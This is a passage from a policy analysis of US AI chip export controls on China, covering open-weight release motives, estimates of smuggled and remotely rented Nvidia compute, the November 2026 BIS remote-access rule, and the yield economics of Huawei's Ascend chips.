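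Alibaba's decision to close its model would support Kumar's argument if the company did so because it now had enough chips to serve the model. The price is some evidence that it had enough. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for overseas users of Qwen3.8-Max, and a company that is turning customers away has little reason to charge less. But Alibaba may have lowered the price because it found a cheaper way to run the model, and it may have closed the model because it decided that its cloud business would earn more from an exclusive one. The government may also have influenced the decision, since it was considering limits on foreign downloads of Chinese models.

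The explanations differ on which models a lab should publish and on what it should do once it has many more chips. Their proponents have not spelled out most of these predictions, but they follow from the arguments:

| Main reason for publishing | Which models the lab publishes | What it does after getting many more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips to serve users | Those that need the most chips to serve | Keeps its next flagship closed |
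| Reputation | The best it has | Goes on publishing until it is well known or in the lead |
| Weakening competitors | Any that can replace a paid American model | Goes on publishing while competitors depend on sales |
| Cloud sales | Many, especially small ones that attract developers | Publishes more, because it has capacity to rent out |
| State policy | Those the government favours | Changes nothing until the policy changes |

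The sizes of the published models already provide a partial test of the inference-scarcity hypothesis. Qwen's developers have released more than 460 models, many small enough to run on a laptop, and have withheld some of the largest. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for this, because small models take few chips to serve. But Moonshot published the enormous K3 while struggling to serve it, which fits the hypothesis and the reputation motive equally well.

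To tell whether a lab releases weights because it lacks chips or because it trails the American leaders, observers would need to see a lab like Moonshot gain a lot of serving capacity while remaining behind. If it then kept its next flagship closed, the chip shortage had probably been a large part of its reason for publishing. If it kept publishing, reputation or the search for customers would be a better explanation. A lab that caught up with the leaders while still short of chips would be just as useful a test. Observers would also need to know how much capacity the lab had when it made each decision, and a pause in subscriptions is only a rough sign of that.

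## How much restricted compute has been smuggled into China?

A Chinese lab that is short of chips can also buy restricted ones illegally. Nobody records these purchases, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How a restricted chip gets to China

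Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers and lists its own data centre as the destination. After delivery, the company or a broker sends them on to China, a practice known as diversion. Resellers in China can advertise the chips fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under American export controls.

Smuggling cases vary widely in size. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who dealt in six chips and a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. William's order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to make sure it was properly installed.

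Diversion is hard to detect because the manufacturer's records show a sale to a customer outside China, and the final buyer has no reason to report the transfer. Chinese funding for an order isn't strong evidence of smuggling, since through 2025 Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres legally. Inspectors can visit the data centre, but a smuggler can show them the wrong machines. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows two men using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers.

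### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversion that Epoch AI counted, and neither has gone to trial.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server manufacturer Supermicro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that they sold servers to China through a pass-through company and deceived inspectors with false documents and dummy servers. Prosecutors say the pass-through company bought $2.5 billion of servers and that most of them went on to China. But Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Supermicro said the indictment named neither the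 company nor its chief executive, according to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*). In October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to a court filing (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw still denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due to start on 2 November, but Patel reports a delay until March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy and that he took part in it, but not what Liaw's role was or how many of the servers reached China.

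The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, began with a discrepancy in its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the missing 50,000 seem to be B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100e. The chips could also be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

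The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) have since confirmed in a joint statement that they are investigating Megaspeed, and that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024. In June 2025, Commerce agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have stepped up their own investigations and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its chips. Nvidia had checked Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns.

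On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers for Megaspeed and other customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used his own companies as a front (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). He is a fugitive. Megaspeed's alleged involvement is now part of a formal accusation, but the company is not a defendant. Even a conviction would not necessarily show where the 50,000 missing chips are.

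### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the total by two routes. One starts from alleged diversions outside China, and the other from the resale market inside it.

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these, Megaspeed for 111,000 and ten smaller cases for the remaining 30,000. In one of the smaller cases, Hao Global, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

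total = alleged compute × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

A simplified calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases reached China, for a total of 191,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, leaves about 150,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Never detected (H100e) |
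|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 | 37,500 |

Epoch AI's full model gives similar results for this route, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because the three rows use the same evidence but different guesses about how much is missing. Epoch AI's middle guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

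Dividing by a detection rate also makes the estimate very sensitive to large new cases. At a rate of 25%, adding a case of 40,000 H100e raises the total by 160,000. But discovering an old scheme does not change how much was smuggled, and may only mean that the detection rate was higher than assumed. Prosecutors have kept bringing cases since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In October they accused the owner of a California technology company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). If those shipments took place before 2026, Epoch AI's allowance for undetected smuggling already covers them, and adding them to its total would count them twice.

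The December indictment also means that some servers may be counted twice, under both Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to buy from Nvidia directly and from another server maker. Removing all Megaspeed chips lowers the simplified total at 25% detection from about 600,000 to 430,000. However, the servers that Shao allegedly ordered through his own companies may never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, in which case there is no overlap.

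Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 resellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 resellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such resellers, which brings the total to 143,000. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI's median resale estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents.

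Epoch AI combined the two routes in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, then averaged the results with more weight on the diversion side. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than the plain average of the two medians, 615,000, because each route has a small chance of a very large total, and an extreme value on either side raises the average. Averaging also narrows the range, but reliably only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. They probably are related, since several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published interval suggests.

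### Why the estimates differ

Two earlier estimates are lower. A CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. In late 2023, CNAS had thought smuggling was still small but likely to grow. ChinaTalk built on the 2024 figure and added an estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions to H100e.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
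| CNAS, for 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI, for 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, for 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more H100e, because it assumes about half of the chips were Blackwells. For 2024, it assumes 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 452,000 counts each of CNAS's chips, rounded to 140,000, as a full H100e.

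The three estimates are well within one another's ranges, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its resale method and its range for sales per reseller from CNAS. A single news story can also change the results, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

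### Did the H20 ban cause a surge?

The best evidence that a restriction increased smuggling comes from the spring of 2025. In April the US government stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it moved to allow sales again. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in between. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban, though Epoch AI thinks it is unclear whether demand recovered after China itself restricted H20 imports.

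This is what one would expect if buyers who lost a legal supply turned to an illegal one. But the $1 billion can't be called a surge without a comparable count for the months before. The estimates can't provide that count because they assume that the ban affected smuggling. For the ban period, Epoch AI raised its upper limit on a reseller's possible sales from 12,000 chips a year to 40,000, and ChinaTalk also built the ban into its simulation.

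Several other things changed at about the same time:

- Nvidia had begun shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the black market. A lab that wanted B200s for training would have wanted them even if the H20 had stayed legal.
- The alleged Supermicro scheme began diverting B200s in April. The $510 million worth that prosecutors trace to April and May could be as much as half of the Financial Times figure. Its organisers had reason to expand once they could get better chips, whatever happened to the H20.
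- Until BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-May, anyone who routed chips through Southeast Asia had a reason to hurry before its caps on imports arrived.

The ban probably increased smuggling, because it took away a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in huge numbers. How much of the $1 billion in smuggling resulted from the ban is unknown.

Even if the H20 restriction caused all of the smuggling, how much of the lost compute the smuggled chips replaced depends on what they were used for. For about five quarters, Chinese customers had bought an average of roughly 300,000 H20s, or 45,000 H100e, per quarter. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 smuggled chips, or 44,000 H100e, which replaced almost all of a quarter's lost arithmetic capacity. But the H20's strength for inference was its memory speed. If the smuggled chips each read memory twice as fast as an H20,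 they replaced only about a sixth of the lost memory speed.

### Smuggling in China's total compute

ChinaTalk counts smuggled chips as one of four sources of Chinese compute:

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
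| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

China seems to have smuggled in about as much compute as it imported legally, which ChinaTalk finds strange. The amounts are similar partly because legal sales began in 2020, when demand was low and chips were weaker, while smugglers mainly carried the newest chips. ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million H100e has some independent support, since a colleague reached nearly the same number by estimating how much compute China's models need. But this does little to confirm the estimate for any one source of compute, because errors in different rows could cancel out.

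Epoch AI describes smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's compute, twice ChinaTalk's share, because it uses a higher estimate of smuggling and leaves out remote access. Putting Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate into ChinaTalk's table gives a share of 22%, and the ends of its interval give 11% and 40%. Smuggling is a substantial source of compute, but on the central estimates it is smaller than either domestic production or remote access.

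The H100e figures omit differences that matter for training. A legally sold H800 counts the same as a smuggled H100, even though the H800 has slower links. But Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how easily other engineers could repair one. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have since burned out.

Smuggled chips may also be scattered among many buyers. One reseller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Buyers also pay more than the manufacturer's price. In two of Epoch AI's cases, $180 million worth of chips sold for $230 million, and $50 million worth sold for $103 million. A lab that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, which is the kind of lasting handicap Heim's compounding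 argument requires.

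## Renting restricted chips in data centres abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could usually rent restricted chips in other countries to train their models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100 equivalents abroad, the largest source in its count of China's compute.

### Why a company could rent what it could not buy

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as a chip or a copy of a program. In January 2009 BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity over a network was not making a controlled export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data and instructions and receives results, while the hardware stays where it is.

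A trained model can be as valuable as the chips used to train it. The model is a file, so the lab that rented the chips can download it. Even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary disk drive.

BIS closed part of this route in October 2023, when it began to require licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It restated the requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers considered the guidance a clarification rather than a new restriction. So a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or American company that had bought them.

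Members of Congress called this a loophole. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to the use of controlled items over the internet or the cloud. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted on its own in November.

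### Who rented, and from whom

Early cases involved companies already on American blacklists. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The later arrangements were larger, and many were in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster there with the American cloud company Oracle. The size of that cluster is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance obtained Nvidia chips through Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba have projects across South-east Asia, and the start-up INF Tech uses a smaller facility whose chip count ChinaTalk regards as confirmed.

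In one of Alibaba's arrangements, Nvidia's customer, the owner of the data centre and the company using the chips were all different. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

The US government has also said that Moonshot used GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in Thailand. Moonshot would have needed a licence from BIS to import these chips into China, but that doesn't make their use in Thailand illegal. If a Thai operator bought them lawfully and Moonshot rented time on them in the first half of 2026, the arrangement would have been much like ByteDance's. It would have broken the rules if, for example, Moonshot was the real buyer or the seller knew of a prohibited military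 use. The government may take a stricter view of such rentals. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule includes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

Not all of this renting was a response to the controls. A Chinese company with customers in Indonesia or Brazil has good reason to run its services near them, whatever chips it can buy at home. ByteDance presumably uses some of its foreign capacity to choose videos for users of TikTok, which isn't available in mainland China. Only the capacity that would otherwise have been in China counts as a response, and no published estimate separates it from the rest.

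### How ChinaTalk reached a million

ChinaTalk gave each project it knew about a range of possible sizes, wide for the ByteDance and Oracle cluster and narrow for INF Tech. It used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for capacity that Chinese companies rent from other American, European and Asian data centres. It then applied a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements and combined the ranges in a simulation. This produced the median of 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

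ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" in its count. Its estimate spans 1.2 million H100e, the widest range of its four sources in absolute terms. The smuggling range is proportionally wider, with a top seven times its bottom, compared with three times for remote access. But that may just mean that ChinaTalk chose narrower inputs for remote access. Smuggling leaves evidence in court cases and resellers' advertisements, while a lawful rental is a private contract that neither side has to disclose. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. It knows even less about the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

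The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Raising it from 1.2 to 2 would increase the total by two-thirds, and the known projects cannot show which figure is right.

It can also be hard to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory are in a Malaysian building that Nvidia did not count, and a Chinese company uses them over a network, they are rented. If they are in Shenzhen, they were smuggled. China has the same compute either way, but removing it would require different rules in each case.

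### What rented chips are good for

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use compute rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay (latency) when data travels between China and the foreign data centre. A reader commented on the article that latency should not prevent training, and that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably the larger obstacle.

Latency between a developer and a rented data centre abroad matters little if the whole training run takes place on one site. The chips exchange data constantly with each other, but the engineers only need to start the run, check on it and copy the result. Latency between sites makes it very hard to combine a cluster in Johor with one in Guizhou for a single run, so a developer can't simply add its rented chips to those it has at home. Several rented sites of 5,000 chips are also less useful for training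 than one site of 20,000.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, and large transfers may need a government security assessment. This hardly affects a developer that trains on public web pages, but it is a bigger problem for one that wants to train abroad on its Chinese users' conversations, or to answer those users from Malaysia. Chips rented abroad are therefore best suited to training on public data and serving customers outside China. A lab that is short of chips at home, such as Moonshot, can still gain by using rented chips to serve its foreign customers and its own chips to serve Chinese ones.

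A Chinese company that rents chips abroad also depends on the data centre's operator, which can cut off its access within hours if the American or host government demands it. American officials can't reach a smuggled chip once it is running in China, although Nvidia won't service it as it can a rented one. Chinese companies that plan years ahead have to discount rented compute for the risk of losing access.

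### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Megaspeed affair had by then become a political crisis. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

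The rule does not make renting an export. It controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to their subsidiaries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With a TPP of about 15,800 for an H100, the threshold is

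12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 300 of the newer B200s.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting 7,000 H100s between ten linked buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later switches them to Alibaba also needs a licence if the switch takes the total above the threshold.

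Data centres that were already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against operators that want more American chips. BIS will review applications case by case rather than presume denial, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

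The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption covers only this five-country requirement, so Oracle, which can bring chips into Johor for an American customer, would still need a licence to supply ByteDance with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

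Foreign companies still seem able to rent restricted chips inside the United States. A chip that an American company installs in Texas has not left the country, so BIS has no export to license. According to Tang and Tran, the Remote Access Security Act would clarify that the controls cover some foreign use of chips in American data centres.

### What fits under the threshold

DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days on a cluster about 2.7 times the size of the threshold. On 760 chips, at the same efficiency, the training would have taken 153 days. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like V3 in five months on a rented site that needs no licence. A run with a hundred times as much computation would take 42 years there, so the threshold is a serious obstacle to training at the frontier.

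It is a weaker obstacle to serving users, because each user's request can be handled separately. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run separate copies of its model at each site. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 such sites to keep all of the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts, which isn't realistic, but they could keep a useful part of it.

The threshold also measures only arithmetic speed, as the 2023 rules did. An operator could fit about 5,000 H20s under it, and together they would read memory eight times as fast as 760 H100s. The rule's main stated purpose is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, so BIS may accept this. But the text also mentions running such models as a danger.

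### Can anyone enforce it?

Malaysia would have to do much of the enforcing, but its government says it lacks the information to do so. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani first told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify how the licences would apply to services for third parties. On 1 December he asked the United States to name the companies that import Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia had no proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

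Blacklists can contain errors. On 24 November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia told its data-centre operators not to serve any of them. BIS had listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that one of these, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian company. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A customer can hide its owner by renting through a shell company in a third country, as smugglers do when they buy chips. In its January 2026 conditions for reopening chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, BIS had already required Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

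An exemption for recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites, may cause the most trouble. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, and the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model within a day. Counting the chips doesn't show which program they are running. Checking the exemption requires records of how the customer uses them, and the customer benefits if those records show only exempt use.

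Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate, though it doesn't supply the missing records.

### The cost to the hosts

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with mainly Chinese customers might struggle to get funding, although money had not left the market. A source in Shanghai who had managed a Malaysian project said up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen".

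The rule can't have caused all of this. Three days before BIS published it, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, lenders were halting about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. Lenders may have expected new restrictions, or the Megaspeed investigation may have frightened them. The industry also had other financial problems. Contracted capacity is a poor measure of what developers would have built because, according to Mustaffa's source, operators reserve more electricity than they may need in order to lock in the price.

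The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero expects financiers and Chinese AI companies to lose the most. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), she writes that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. American cloud companies have an advantage over local competitors because they don't need a licence to bring chips into the five countries for customers outside China.

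American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned earlier that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit American AI development as well as that of adversaries. The new rule avoids some of this harm by exempting American companies from the five-country requirement, but they lose Chinese customers abroad and have to check who owns their other customers.

Beijing objected the day after BIS issued the rule. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua (2026), and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. The timing was awkward for both governments. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Xi was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen and that their trade truce was due to end in January.

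### Where the demand goes

Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will still want compute. Suppose that developers in the invented country from the first section can also rent chips abroad, and that after they have rented r thousand chips, the next one costs (40 + r) thousand dollars. They rent 20,000 chips, smuggle 10,000 and make 10,000 at home. The table shows what happens if the seller's government then stops all the renting.

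| | Rented | Smuggled | Home-made | Total | Value of the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | $60,000 |
| Renting stopped | 0 | 14,000 | 18,000 | 32,000 | $68,000 |
| Renting stopped, home production cannot grow | 0 | 16,700 | 10,000 | 26,700 | $73,000 |
| Renting stopped, each smuggled chip costs $10,000 more | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | $70,000 |

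In the second row, other sources replace 12,000 of the 20,000 lost chips. The third row is closer to the first months after a restriction, when home production has no time to grow. Smuggling rises by two-thirds, but the country loses more compute overall than in the second row.

The November rule may come closer to the last row, because it also makes smuggling harder. The five countries include the main transit points for diverted chips, and chip shipments to those countries now need a licence unless the buyer is American. The end of unlicensed renting could also help investigators, because a Chinese company that pays for a large order in Malaysia now needs a licence to back up a claim that it only plans to rent the chips.

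Cutting off these rentals could, however, encourage smuggling. An operator that loses its Chinese customers in February may be left with thousands of chips and a large loan to repay. It should be able to rent the chips to someone else while AI chips are scarce worldwide, but a smuggler may offer more. The chips would already be in South-east Asia, so no exporter would need to apply for a licence to bring them in.

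Investigators will not be able to tell from the black-market price which of these is happening, because the value of another chip rises in every row where renting stops, even the one where smugglers sell no more than before. A higher price in Shenzhen after 17 February would suggest that the rule had made compute scarcer in China, but investigators would still have to find out how many chips had arrived.

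## Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry?

A Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia chips it rents abroad can buy Huawei's Ascend chips at home. The chip controls bring customers to Huawei, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many Ascends its suppliers can make and how good those chips are.

In the invented country from the first section, a ban on chip sales raised home production from nothing to 18,000 chips. Suppose the seller also restricts chipmaking machines, so that home-made chips cost 50 + 2d thousand dollars instead of 50 + d. Home production then settles at 11,250, more than a third lower, and smuggling rises from 14,000 to 16,250. The two restrictions together still speed up the country's chip industry compared with no restrictions, but by less than the chip ban alone.

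### How a wafer becomes an AI chip

A chipmaker uses light to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. An AI chip combines dies that do arithmetic with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chipmakers name each process generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines print with 13.5-nanometre light. SMIC can't buy them, so it uses ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose 193-nanometre light prints coarser patterns. To get a fine pattern, SMIC splits it into several coarse ones and exposes the wafer once for each. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 printing steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on the older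 machines. The extra exposures tie up machines and create more chances for defects. The report cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of dies that work) as low as 20%.

Yield matters more than the price of a wafer:

cost per good die = cost of a wafer / (dies per wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs TSMC $10,000 and SMIC $14,500, and holds about 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts TSMC's yield on its 7-nanometre process at about 90% and SMIC's at below 50%. At 90%, TSMC gets 72 good dies for $139 each. If SMIC's yield is 20%, which is the worst case here, it gets 16 for $906 each. A 910C needs two dies, so the silicon would cost SMIC about $1,800 instead of $280. A government could easily subsidise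 the difference on a chip that might sell for $20,000. The loss of output is more serious, because SMIC would have to process 4.5 wafers to get as many good dies as TSMC gets from one.

Large dies suffer most. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, then

yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. It implies 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for dies of 400, the size Huawei chose for its new Ascend 950. A wafer then produces about 50 good dies instead of 14, with more than twice as much working silicon in total.

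SMIC's capacity is probably no longer the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which need 3 million dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is 60,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates that SMIC will have the capacity to make that many advanced wafers every month in 2026. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other designers, and it may get fewer than 50 good dies per wafer, but it should still be able to make more dies than China has memory for. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

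Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Many Chinese teams therefore use Ascends for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. The controls may help Huawei most with software, because customers who can't get Nvidia's chips find the faults in CANN, and Huawei can fix them without ASML's lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun.

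### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

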